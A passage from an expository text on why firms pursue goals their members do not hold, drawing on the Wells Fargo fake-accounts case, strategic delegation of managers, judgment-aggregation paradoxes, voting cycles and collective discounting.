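where B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one, and k is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. Suppose an extra hour of selling is worth £10 to Tarnside, an extra hour of listening is worth £24, and each extra hour of selling costs half an hour of listening. The best rate is then 10 − 12 = −£2. A negative bonus would only encourage advisers to hide their sales, so head office does best to pay no bonus at all. If the tasks help each other, k is negative and the best bonus is larger than B₁.

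Some business practices fit this account. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of fast-food chains in which franchisees keep at least 90% of their restaurant's sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit reward for sales or profit. The franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. These studies predate Holmstrom and Milgrom's work, so they support the account less strongly than a successful prediction would have.

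The manager in Jensen and Meckling's example enjoyed the grand office. At Tarnside, by contrast, customers are neglected even though neither the adviser nor the directors want this. The neglect is a by-product rather than a goal, and Tarnside still steers towards the number of accounts.

### The accounts at Wells Fargo

Something very similar happened at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks. It told investors that it sold customers only what they needed, and its 2012 statement of values included the sentence "We start with what the customer needs". In February 2020 the bank settled a criminal investigation through a *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice. In it, the bank admitted that the Community Bank, the division that ran its branches, had pressed employees to sell large volumes of products, often with little regard to whether customers needed or would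 use them.

The number of products sold was an important part of how managers judged everyone from tellers to regional executives. The division's leaders raised the sales plans nearly every year until 2013, although by about 2010 people in various parts of the division thought the targets were far too high to meet honestly. Thousands of employees cheated, which the bank's staff called "gaming". Some forged signatures, and some moved customers' money into new accounts without permission, because employees got credit for an account only once it contained money. Others entered false telephone numbers or the bank's own email addresses so that customers wouldn't find out.

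The bank's own analysis for May 2011 to July 2015 found 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers might not have authorised, according to the CFPB (2016), the federal regulator for consumer finance. Fortune (2016) also reported roughly 565,000 credit card applications of the same kind. These are suspected rather than proven fakes, but they cover only four years. In the 2020 agreement, the bank admitted opening millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products between 2002 and 2016. It paid $185 million in penalties to three public authorities in 2016 and another $3 billion in 2020.

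About 85,000 of the suspicious deposit accounts (6%) incurred fees, which came to some $2 million, or roughly $24 each. That is very little for a division that supplied more than half of the bank's revenue, which suggests that the bank's aim was not to collect fees on fake accounts.

Few people at the bank, if any, seem to have wanted these accounts for their own sake. An employee who forged a signature wanted to earn a bonus, avoid a reprimand or keep the job, and a genuine sale would have done just as well. Some managers told their staff to cheat, but they wanted the fake accounts as a way to meet their own targets. The division's leaders knew of the problem from 2002, and in 2004 an internal investigator described it in an email as a "growing plague". The agreement states that until about 2015 they regarded poor sales quality as a necessary by-product of higher sales. Like Pettit's mountaineer,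 they foresaw the harm but did not aim at it.

The division's leaders wanted a higher *cross-sell metric*, the average number of the bank's products per household. The bank published this figure for at least sixteen years and presented it to investors as proof that its strategy worked. The pay of certain executives, including the head of the division, depended partly on the metric's growth. When regional executives and senior staff objected to the sales plans, the division head refused to change the model fundamentally. In October 2012 the head of the deposit products group told a colleague that she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

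In 2013, when honest sales could no longer raise the cross-sell figure, it still grew by 0.11 products per household, and the bank announced a record. But 0.04 of that growth came from a type of account that the division had just added to the calculation without telling investors, and the rest came from accounts that nobody had used for at least a year. The division later developed a second measure that counted only products in use, but decided not to publish it, partly because investors might have asked about past sales practices. Because the figure kept rising by new methods when old ones stopped working, growth in the cross-sell metric describes the division's effective goal much better than customer welfare does, and probably better than profit.

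The bank did not pursue the metric single-mindedly, however. Between 2011 and 2016 it referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300 for breaking its sales rules, almost all of them from the branches. Tighter controls helped stop the metric's growth in 2014. So the bank dismissed people for cheating while keeping the targets that had led them to cheat. Cyert and March would have called this a quasi-resolution of conflict.

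The division's leaders told the board that individual misconduct had caused the trouble. In Wells Fargo's *Board Report* (2017), the independent directors who later investigated instead identified the root cause as a distorted sales culture and performance management system, combined with aggressive sales management. Their explanation is more plausible, since dishonest individuals alone would not account for thousands of employees in separate branches falsifying the same kinds of record. According to the agreement, gaming lasted until 2016, when the division abolished its product sales goals. That timing also fits the directors' explanation, although public exposure and the first large fines came in the same year and would have discouraged cheating anyway. The board didn't regard the system as an excuse for executives, and Wells Fargo (2017) announced that its actions on their pay had passed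 $180 million.

As far as anyone can tell from these documents, Wells Fargo resembles Tarnside in that the firm's goals differed sharply from its members' personal goals but not from their role goals. Even the difference from personal goals is uncertain, because criminal settlements don't record whether some executive took pride in the figure for its own sake.

### Paying a manager to pursue sales

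At Wells Fargo, the count of products was a poor substitute for what shareholders wanted. Under some conditions, though, an owner who wants only profit can gain by deliberately paying a manager to pursue something else. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a commitment to aims other than one's own can be an advantage in a conflict. John Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, 1987) and Sklivas (*The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, 1987) applied this idea to firms whose owners hire managers, in a theory called *strategic delegation*.

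Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each chooses a quantity, q₁ or q₂, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs 40 to make. Firm 1's profit is therefore

(100 − q₁ − q₂ − 40)q₁ = (60 − q₁ − q₂)q₁.

For a given q₂, firm 1's profit is highest where its slope, 60 − 2q₁ − q₂, is zero, so firm 1's best output is q₁ = (60 − q₂)/2. Likewise, firm 2's best output is q₂ = (60 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold only when each firm makes 20 units. The price is then 60, and each firm earns a profit of 20 per unit, or 400 in total.

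Owner 1 would like to frighten firm 2 into producing less. For every two extra units that firm 2 expects from firm 1, it will cut its own output by one. If we put firm 2's response into firm 1's profit, we get

(60 − q₁ − (60 − q₁)/2)q₁ = (30 − q₁/2)q₁,

which is highest at q₁ = 30. Firm 2 then makes 15, the price is 55, and firm 1 earns 15 × 30 = 450. Firm 2 earns only 225.

But firm 2 has no reason to believe a threat from owner 1 to make 30 units. If firm 2 cut its output to 15, firm 1's most profitable output would be (60 − 15)/2 = 22.5, so a profit-seeking owner would make 22.5 instead of 30. Firm 2 can work this out, so it ignores the threat and both firms make 20 again. Owner 1 needs to put somebody in charge who really will make 30.

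A manager will do so if given the right pay incentive. Suppose the manager's pay rises with (1 − s) × profit + s × sales revenue, where s is the weight on revenue. Profit is revenue minus 40q₁, so this mixture equals revenue minus 40(1 − s)q₁. The manager therefore behaves like a profit-maximiser whose unit cost is k = 40(1 − s) instead of 40, and chooses q₁ = (100 − k − q₂)/2. To get 30 units when firm 2 makes 15, owner 1 needs k = 25, which means s = 0.375. The owner can adjust the fixed part of the salary so that the manager earns only the going rate.

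Owner 2 can of course do the same. Suppose manager 2 acts on a unit cost of k₂, and so makes (100 − k₂ − q₁)/2 units. Real costs are still 40, so firm 1's real profit is

(60 − q₁ − (100 − k₂ − q₁)/2)q₁ = (10 + k₂/2 − q₁/2)q₁,

and owner 1 wants a manager who will make q₁ = 10 + k₂/2. Owner 2 faces an identical problem. They therefore choose the same k, and each firm makes the same output q, with q = 10 + k/2. The managers' own choices require q = (100 − k − q)/2, or q = (100 − k)/3. These two equations hold together only if k = 28 and q = 24. Since 28 is 40 × 0.7, each manager maximises 0.7 × profit + 0.3 × sales revenue. The price falls to 52, and each firm earns 12 × 24 = 288.

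| What the owners reward | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Profit of firms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reward profit only | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 and 400 |
| Owner 1 gives sales a weight of 0.375; owner 2 rewards profit only | 30 and 15 | 55 | 450 and 225 |
| Both give sales a weight of 0.3 | 24 and 24 | 52 | 288 and 288 |
| Owner 1 goes back to profit only; owner 2 keeps a weight of 0.3 | 16 and 28 | 56 | 256 and 448 |

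Both owners would be better off if neither had paid their managers for sales. But an owner who alone stops doing so earns 256 instead of 288, so neither will stop. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Customers gain because they get more units at a lower price.

### Whose objective is it?

In the third row of the table, the owners want profit and the managers want their pay. Yet the best description of each firm's behaviour is that it pursues a mixture of seven parts profit to three parts revenue. When its rival makes 24 units, a firm that maximised profit would make 18 and earn 324, but each of these firms makes 24 and earns 288. The mixture also predicts how they would adjust. If the unit cost rose from 40 to 50 and the contracts stayed the same, the managers would act as if the cost were 35, and each firm's output would fall to about 21.7, whereas two profit-maximising firms would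 each cut output to 16.7. The mixture meets the definition of an effective goal, though no member holds it as a personal goal.

A sceptic can correctly reply that the manager pursues the mixture, because the job rewards doing so. The mixture is the manager's role goal, just as new accounts were for Tarnside's branch managers. The owners also accept the mixture as a means to profit. Owner 1 chose it in the second row because it raised profit from 400 to 450, and a sensible owner would not object to it merely because it differs from the owner's own goal.

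But calling it a role goal doesn't explain why the role has that goal. At Tarnside, one could say that head office had chosen a bad measure and should choose a better one. Neither owner here has made such a mistake. Each understands the whole situation and chooses the best contract given what the other has done, yet each earns 288 when both could have earned 400. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 come from the demand for the product, the cost of making it and the presence of a rival, and the only preference that enters the calculation is for more money.

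Strategic delegation does not make the firm an agent in the philosopher's sense. Suppose a landlord who wants to discourage tenants from disputing their bills hires a solicitor and pays by the number of cases that go to court. Together they will pursue lawsuits that the landlord would rather avoid and the solicitor doesn't enjoy. Their separate motives and the contract between them explain everything they do, and it would be odd to say that they had created a third party who wants the lawsuits. The same explanation works for an owner and a manager in the duopoly. Strategic delegation shows that rational people can use a contract to create an objective that none of them has, which is a much weaker conclusion than that they have created a new agent.

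### How far the result applies

Strategic delegation works only if the rival can see the contract. Suppose owner 1 secretly gives sales a weight of 0.375 while firm 2 keeps making 20 units. Manager 1 will make (100 − 25 − 20)/2 = 27.5 units, and firm 1 will earn 12.5 × 27.5, or about 344, which is less than the 400 it earned before. A secret contract can't influence the rival, so the owner does best to reward profit alone. In *Strategic incentives for market share*, Ritz (2005) credits this objection mainly to Michael Katz (1991) and says most later work in the area is an attempt to answer it.

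The contract also has to be hard to change. Once firm 2 has committed to 15 units, owner 1 and manager 1 could drop their agreement and make 22.5 units. The firm would earn about 506 instead of 450, and they could share the difference. If firm 2 expects this, it won't cut its output. A long-term contract that the owner has announced publicly helps, but only if the two parties can't privately renegotiate it later.

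Large companies do sometimes meet the first condition, at least in part. American companies with publicly traded shares must report how they pay their executives, and Ritz found in these reports that General Motors, Ford and Morgan Stanley used market share as one of the measures for setting rewards. Merrill Lynch, an investment bank, described its pay programme as aligned with maximising shareholder value, yet listed market share as one of the factors. Ritz calculates that contracts based on market share would serve an owner better than contracts based on sales revenue, and would put two competing firms in a less severe prisoner's dilemma.

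These documents show that boards reward size as well as profit, but not why. A board may use market share because it is a convenient sign of how well a manager is doing when the whole industry has a bad year. Or managers may simply like running large firms. At General Motors, management itself recommended "very aggressive performance targets" to the committee. Ritz takes this as a hint that the company wanted to commit itself to tough competition, but the executives could equally have preferred such targets. Ritz acknowledges that the evidence is selective, since it comes mainly from two industries.

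The direction of the bias depends on how firms compete. In the example they choose quantities, and a firm gains when its rival expects it to be aggressive. If they choose prices and their products are similar but not identical, a firm gains when its rival expects it to be gentle, because a rival that expects high prices will raise its own. Fershtman and Judd find that owners then reward managers for less than the full profit on an extra sale. According to Sklivas, hiring managers makes price competition more like collusion and quantity competition more like perfect competition. In both cases the manager doesn't maximise the firm's profit, so what the firm pursues still differs from what its owners want.

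Data on executive pay fit the model of price competition better than the model of quantity competition. In *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Aggarwal and Samwick (1996) modeled owners who could also tie a manager's pay to the success of rival firms. If firms compete on price, owners should want to do this, because a manager who benefits when the whole industry does well has less reason to start a price war. The more easily customers can switch between the firms' products, the more weight the contract should put on rivals' results relative to the firm's own. Aggarwal and Samwick combined data on executives' pay at large American corporations with census figures on industry concentration and found the predicted pattern. Their results did not support the model in which firms compete on quantity.

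If they are right, the typical executive has an incentive to protect competitors' profits, which is an even stranger objective for a firm whose shareholders want it to do well. But executives were not assigned to industries at random. More competitive industries differ from less competitive ones in many ways, and some of those differences could affect pay for reasons unrelated to strategy.

Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter decides who faces which incentives. Volunteers play owners and managers in a small market and earn money based on how well they do. Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann ran the first of these experiments in 2004, and owners in it could choose only the terms of a contract based on profit and revenue. A second experiment, *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* (2008), let owners choose between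 that kind of contract and one that rewarded the manager for beating the rival firm. It provided far more support than the first for the prediction that owners will reward something other than profit alone. Owners clearly preferred the contracts based on relative performance, as the theory predicted.

The managers' output did not respond to the type of contract or its terms, although the argument for strategic delegation depends on it doing so. The paper suggests that fairness may be part of the reason. In the theory, a manager accepts any contract that pays as much as the next best job, however much of the profit the owner keeps, but real people often turn down a share they consider insultingly small. They may also dislike a contract that pushes them to compete aggressively with the other firm.

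If managers largely ignore the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on profit and revenue, those weights don't predict what the firm does, and the mixture is closer to a stated goal than to an effective one. The bankers at Wells Fargo, who could lose their jobs over a missed quota, responded to their incentives far more strongly than the volunteers did.

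## How voting can commit a firm to what its members reject

Pay schemes can lead a firm to act against what its members want by changing what people do at work. Voting can have the same effect even when everyone votes honestly and nobody earns anything from the result.

### A pay cut that no worker wants

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines an employee-owned company. The employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise so that the company can buy equipment to protect them from electrocution. They have agreed to ask whether the danger is serious, whether the equipment would work, and whether each of them could bear the loss. A worker who answers yes to all three questions will favour giving up the rise, and otherwise will oppose it.

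| Worker | Is the danger serious? | Would the equipment work? | Is the loss bearable? | View of the pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Against, 3 to 0 |

A doubts the equipment, B thinks the danger is slight, and C can't afford to lose the money. If they vote on the pay cut itself, which Pettit calls the conclusion-centred procedure, they reject it unanimously. Under the premise-centred procedure, they vote on each of the three questions, and a chair draws the conclusion that follows from the majority answers. The company then accepts a pay cut that every one of its owners and employees opposes.

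This is strong divergence over a decision, and it requires at least three questions. A question passes only if fewer than half the members vote no. If two questions pass, at least one member must have voted yes on both and so supports the conclusion. If three pass, it is possible that every member voted no at least once and so rejects the conclusion.

In a company of three, the workers would probably notice that they all opposed the pay cut and would vote again. The result is more likely to stand if they never vote on the pay cut itself, since each may then assume that the others want it, or if the group has to base its decision on set grounds. Pettit's examples of such groups are promotions committees, trusts that follow a trustee's instructions, and corporations that have to comply with policies their shareholders have endorsed.

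### From courtrooms to boardrooms

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Kornhauser and Sager's *The Many as One* uses the example of a breach-of-contract claim, in which the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| Judge | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Y | No | Yes | No |
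| Z | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The defendant loses if the court votes on each issue separately but wins if it votes on the case as a whole. Kornhauser and Sager named this the *doctrinal paradox*. It is less extreme than the pay cut example because one judge thinks the defendant is liable.

Pettit calls the general problem the *discursive dilemma*, since any group that reasons its way to decisions can run into it. The group must either follow its members on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule its members. It can overrule them on a premise rather than the conclusion. The three workers, for example, could start from their unanimous refusal and infer that the equipment wouldn't work, even though two of them believe it would.

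Many boards never vote on reasons. One director may want to close a branch because it loses money and another because the building is damp, but they only need to agree to close it. Pettit accepts that such a group has no shared premises to vote on, but points out that its earlier decisions can serve as premises. In his example, a political party promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else.

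Tarnside's board could get into the same position. Suppose the lender has three directors and can pay to refurbish its branches only by cutting the dividend or borrowing.

| Director | March: keep the dividend? | June: refurbish? | September: borrow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. The board keeps the dividend in March and approves the refurbishment in June, both by two votes to one. In September two of the three directors oppose borrowing, but the board's earlier decisions leave no other way to pay for the refurbishment. With one more earlier decision, all three directors could have opposed the final step, as the workers opposed the pay cut.

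The board could reverse one of its earlier votes. Pettit thinks a group can do this occasionally but not routinely, because members and outsiders would stop taking it seriously. Reversing a vote may also be expensive, because by September Tarnside may have signed a contract with the builders, and its shareholders may have made plans for the dividend.

### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that a very broad class of rules, not just majority voting, has this problem. They consider a group of at least two people who judge two separate claims, P and Q, and also whether both are true. Each member's views are complete (the member accepts every claim or its denial), consistent (the member never accepts both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the claims he or she already accepts). The group needs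 a rule that turns the members' views into collective views with the same three properties.

List and Pettit set three conditions for the rule. *Universal domain* requires it to work whatever rational views the members hold. *Anonymity* requires that it not matter who holds which views, so if two members exchanged all their opinions, the group's views would stay the same. *Systematicity* requires the group's verdict on a claim to depend only on the members' verdicts on that claim, and in the same way for every claim. Together, the last two conditions mean that if seven votes out of ten are enough to establish one claim, they are enough to establish any other. The theorem is that no rule satisfies all three conditions and always gives the group complete, consistent and deductively closed views.

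The court case contains most of the proof. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "the defendant broke it". Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "P and Q are not both true". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters counts, so the court must accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that P and Q are both true, because it has not accepted "P and Q are not both true". But this implies P, which the court has not accepted.

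Universal domain means that we can't rule out these three judges' combination of views in advance. For a larger court with an odd number of judges, we can add judges in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither, and the same argument applies. The argument is simpler with an even number, because half the judges can accept the claim that P and Q are both true while the other half accept its negation. A rule based only on how many judges accept each claim must then accept both the claim and its negation, or neither.

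### What firms give up instead

A firm that keeps its views consistent has to give up one of the conditions, and its choice affects how far its decisions can differ from its members' opinions.

List and Pettit think many corporate bodies give up anonymity. Their directors have the authority to keep the organisation's position coherent whatever the other members think, although shareholders can revolt. In a milder version, a chair decides only when the votes conflict. Either way, the firm ends up with views that at least one influential person can defend.

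Voting on premises gives up systematicity, because the group counts votes on some claims and derives its position on others. Following precedent does the same, with the oldest decisions as the premises, so the order of votes can change a firm's policy even when its members' opinions stay the same. If Tarnside's three directors had voted on borrowing in March and on the dividend in June, they would have rejected borrowing and kept the dividend, and would then have had to drop the refurbishment that two of them wanted.

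Firms that use expert committees give up both conditions because different people decide different questions. Suppose the company in Pettit's example asks A, an electrician, about the danger, C, an engineer, about the equipment, and B, who does the accounts, about the cost. All three answer yes and the company cuts pay, but each of them thinks the cut is a mistake. In a large firm, where the experts may never meet, it's possible that nobody would notice they all disagreed with the decision. But they would be less likely to disagree with it if they trusted one another's expertise. If A accepted C's opinion of the equipment, A would support the pay cut.

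Discussion may avoid the conflict by bringing members' views closer together, which in effect gives up universal domain. The members don't have to agree completely, as long as they can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the yeses are on one side and all the noes on the other. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle then belongs to every majority, so the group's views are that person's views. The three workers can't form such a line because each is the only one to say no to some question. All three would therefore have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

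A firm can also give up completeness and leave a question undecided unless its members overwhelmingly agree. If the group votes on k claims, counting a claim and its denial as one, it will never contradict itself as long as it accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any one accepted claim, so even if different people reject each claim, at least one member accepts them all, and that member's views are consistent. The pay-cut vote involves four claims, so acceptance takes more than three-quarters of the votes. With three workers, that means all of them, and they agree unanimously only on refusing the pay cut. But a group with such a high threshold often can't decide anything, and a firm has to decide whether to buy the equipment.

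### Majority cycles and the power of the chair

A critic could object that most business votes are about what people want, not about what is true. Kornhauser and Sager think reasons matter much less for such votes. In their example, three friends choose between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro and Lisa wants the ribs, each because she thinks the food is better there. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants the bistro because it is round the corner. If the friends voted on reasons, they would decide which food is better and go for ribs. But two of them want the bistro, and it would be bizarre to deny Jane her vote because she cares more about distance.

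Preferences are not easy to combine even if we ignore reasons. Suppose Tarnside has £3 million to spare and its three directors rank the possible uses as follows.

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Higher dividend | Better branches | Lower fees |
| Second | Better branches | Lower fees | Higher dividend |
| Third | Lower fees | Higher dividend | Better branches |

The first and third directors prefer the dividend to the branches, the first and second prefer the branches to lower fees, and the second and third prefer lower fees to the dividend. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although each director's own ranking is consistent. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem extends beyond majority rule. Suppose a voting rule always produces a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares two options only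 by how members rank those two. If there are at least three options, the rule must follow a single member.

If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins. A chair who wants the dividend can therefore get it by starting with branches against lower fees, because the branches win that vote and then lose to the dividend. A chair who wants lower fees can start with the dividend against the branches.

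With a fourth option, the chair can get the board to adopt a plan that every director thinks is worse than another proposal. Suppose somebody suggests cutting fees and spending part of the money on advertising the cut. All three directors consider the advertising a waste, so each ranks this plan just below the simple fee cut. The chair first has the board vote between branches and the simple fee cut, and branches win. The dividend then beats branches. Finally, the fee cut with advertising beats the dividend, because the second and third directors prefer it. Each round was decided by majority vote, yet all three directors prefer the simple fee cut, which lost in the first round, to the plan they adopted. Directors who saw this coming might have voted differently in that round.

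### Patient and impatient members

Members of a firm may also differ in how long they are willing to wait. Economists describe patience with a *discount factor*, the value today of one unit of benefit a year from now. Suppose a firm has two equal partners, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.5. The firm can give each partner 10 units of benefit now or 13 in a year. The patient partner values the later benefit at 0.9 × 13 = 11.7 and would wait. The impatient partner values it at 6.5 and would take the 10.

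The partners settle such disagreements by adding their valuations and choosing the option with the larger total. Taking the benefit now gives 10 + 10 = 20, and waiting gives 11.7 + 6.5 = 18.2, so the firm takes the 10 now. Now suppose they choose today between 10 in ten years and 13 in eleven years.

| | Patient partner | Impatient partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in ten years | 10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.49 | 10 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.01 | 3.50 |
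| 13 in eleven years | 13 × 0.9¹¹ = 4.08 | 13 × 0.5¹¹ = 0.01 | 4.09 |

This time the firm chooses to wait. The patient partner always prefers to wait and the impatient one never does, but benefits ten years away are worth so little to the impatient partner that the patient one's valuation determines which option has the higher total. If the partners repeat the calculation after ten years, the firm will abandon its plan and take the 10.

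Jackson and Yariv (*Collective Dynamic Choice*, 2011) show that adding up valuations always causes this kind of reversal if the members differ only in their discount factors. They call it *present bias*, because the group is less patient about the present than about the future. They also prove a more general theorem, which assumes that each member has a constant discount factor, that everyone evaluates the same stream of benefits, and that a smooth formula ranks the streams for the group. If the group always follows a unanimous preference and never changes its ranking of two plans just because both move by the same number of years, it must use the discount factor of one of its members. If no two members have the same discount factor, that member's preferences determine all of the group's rankings.

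The partners might try to compromise on a discount factor of 0.7 and use it consistently, as firms often evaluate projects at a single rate. But suppose a customer offers them a job that pays a deposit of 47 now, costs 140 to carry out next year, and pays a final 100 the year after.

| Discount factor | Value of the job |
|---|---|
| 0.9 (patient partner) | 47 − 126 + 81 = 2 |
| 0.5 (impatient partner) | 47 − 70 + 25 = 2 |
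| 0.7 (the firm's compromise) | 47 − 98 + 49 = −2 |

Both partners want the job, the impatient one mainly for the deposit and the patient one mainly for the final payment, but the firm rejects it because of its formula. This is another case of strong divergence, produced by a compromise that looks sensible. Jackson and Yariv use a similar example to explain their proof. The problem arises only with at least three dates. If the partners chose only between single payments, a factor of 0.7 would be consistent and would never lead the firm to go against them both.

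Voting on spending plans wouldn't solve the problem either. Jackson and Yariv show that majority voting produces cycles when the members differ only in their discount factors, no majority has the same one, and the range of possible plans is wide enough.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the reversals depend on assuming that each member's weight stays the same whenever the group reconsiders. In the first example, the firm would keep its ten-year plan if the partners carried their original valuations forward. The patient partner would then have about 357 times the weight of the impatient one, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 357 times 0.5¹⁰. No partner would strictly be a dictator, but the impatient one would have almost no say. A partnership might bind itself this way with a long-term contract. A board whose directors have equal votes every year is closer to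 Jackson and Yariv's assumption.

Two experiments on how groups choose over time had very different results. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) asked volunteers to choose for other people whose discount factors differed. Three-quarters of the volunteers showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent. In the working paper that describes the design, only one of the 60 volunteers was consistent. Nobody waited for money, because the experimenters used the discount factors to convert later benefits into smaller payments. In one choice, two members would get 105 each from the earlier benefit, or 32 and 144 from the later one. In the delayed version, they would get 21 and 95 from the earlier benefit, or 6 and 130 from the later one. Someone who added up the payments would choose the earlier benefit in the first case (210 against 176) and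 the later one in the second (136 against 116).

In that experiment one person decided for the group, but in Denant-Boèmont, Diecidue and L'Haridon (2013), *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, groups of five decided for themselves. In three sessions four weeks apart, the members told one another how they intended to vote and then voted by majority on real payments arriving on different dates. On their own, the participants were impatient and often inconsistent, but the groups were patient and highly consistent. This doesn't refute the theorem, since the choices were between single payments and discussion may have brought the members' views together. But it is good evidence that groups can avoid the reversals that come from adding up fixed preferences if their members talk before they vote.

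### From a decision to a goal

These examples show that ordinary procedures can lead a firm to a decision that every member opposes. To have a lasting goal that its members don't share, the firm would also have to keep working towards the same result when circumstances changed. For example, if the supplier of the safety equipment went bankrupt a week after the workers' vote, that vote alone would not determine whether the company looked for another supplier.

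The company's practice of following its earlier answers might settle whether it has a goal of its own. It has already decided that the danger is serious and that the workers can bear the loss. If those answers bind later meetings, any device that a majority believes will work should pass, and the company may keep trading pay for safety for years. That would begin to look like an effective goal. Pettit relies on this kind of consistency over time to argue that some groups have minds of their own, though other philosophers dispute his argument. But the workers would have to leave the earlier answers in place each time, and they have a strong reason to reopen them because they all dislike the results.

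Cycles and reversals count against the idea that a firm has goals of its own. If Tarnside's spending depends on which option the chair puts to a vote last, a new chair can change the policy without any director changing their mind. Likewise, a partnership that plans to wait and then takes the money early is hard to describe as pursuing one goal. In these cases, the firm's decisions differ from what its members want partly because the firm has no consistent goal.

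### How often votes conflict

Nobody seems to have counted how often company boards vote in these patterns, and it would be hard to do because boards seldom take separate votes on their reasons. Courts publish their reasons, and by 2010 scholars had identified eleven US Supreme Court cases in which a voting paradox arose from the treatment of precedent. *Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* defines paradoxical decisions as those in which a majority of the justices reject every possible rationale for a judgment that a majority supports. Lower courts then have trouble working out what rule to follow.

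Probability models give a rough idea of how often the paradox occurs. If the three judges in the contract case each toss a coin for each issue, 6 of the 64 possible combinations produce the paradox, or about 9%. In a large group, the probability depends heavily on how much support each claim has. If each of ten thousand shareholders has a 60% chance of accepting each of two claims, independently, both claims will almost certainly pass, but only about 36% of the shareholders will accept both, so the paradox is nearly certain. If the chance is 80%, about 64% will accept both, and the paradox almost never occurs. *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* proves general results about when the probability of the paradox approaches 1 as the group grows and when it approaches 0.

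Shareholders and directors don't form their opinions independently, since they read the same reports and talk to one another. *The Semi-Random Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradoxes* allows any pattern of dependence between members' underlying judgments, then adds independent errors. Under mild conditions, as the group grows, the probability of the paradox is either zero, falls exponentially, falls in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, or stays roughly constant.

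The unanimous version, in which every question passes but every worker rejects the conclusion, is much less common. If three workers answer the three questions about the pay cut by tossing coins, it occurs in 6 of the 512 possible combinations of answers, or 1.2%. With seven workers the figure falls to about 0.5%, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who answers yes to all three questions and so accepts the conclusion.

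## How takeovers and competition shape a firm's objective

The patient and impatient partners could not agree on whether their firm should give each of them 10 now or 13 in a year. If these had been pounds and a bank had been willing to lend to either partner at 10%, both would have chosen to wait. The impatient partner could borrow £11.80 against next year's £13 and spend it at once, which is better than having £10. Patience would then affect when each partner spends the money but not which plan each prefers. Economists use similar reasoning to explain why shareholders with very different personal goals might all want their firm to maximise its market value.

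### When shareholders agree

Hart and Zingales (2022) write in *The New Corporate Governance* that all shareholders would want this if no firm is big enough to affect prices, markets are complete, and firms cause no *externalities*. Markets are complete when people can buy and sell everything they care about, including a claim to a pound if next summer is dry. Externalities are costs or benefits to outsiders that prices leave out, such as pollution.

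Under these conditions, a plan that adds £1 million to the firm's value makes the owner of 1% of the shares £10,000 richer and changes nothing else for her. A shareholder who wants to spend the money on wine and one who wants to give it to a donkey sanctuary will both vote for the plan. A cautious shareholder who thinks the plan too risky will also vote for it, then sell the shares and buy something safer. These shareholders have different personal goals and agree on market value only because it is a means to whatever each of them wants.

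Shareholders may no longer agree if the firm has power over prices. Suppose a ferry company with 1,000 shares is an island's only link to the mainland, and raising the fare by £1 would add £20,000 to its yearly profit, or £20 per share. An islander who owns one share and makes fifty crossings a year would pay £50 more in fares to gain £20, so he'll vote against the rise. A shareholder who works on the ferry may likewise want wages above the level that maximizes profit.

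Incomplete markets can also give shareholders a reason to oppose a more profitable plan. If one company's shares are the only investment that does well when the potato harvest fails, a chip-shop owner who holds them as insurance may not want the company to switch to a more profitable business. Hart and Zingales consider this a minor problem in a large economy, because other chip-shop owners would bid up the shares until the price reflected the value of the insurance. They also know of no case in which shareholders pushed a firm to cut its prices because they were its customers.

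Shareholders who own stakes in competing firms may agree on a goal other than maximizing each firm's value. In the earlier example of two firms that choose how much to make, each made 20 units and earned 400 when both owners rewarded profit alone. If the same people owned both firms, they would want each to make only 15 units, because the price would rise to 70 and each would earn 450. Hart and Zingales cite a study that found American domestic air fares were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had no shareholders in common. Another study disputes this, so it isn't clear how much the problem matters in practice.

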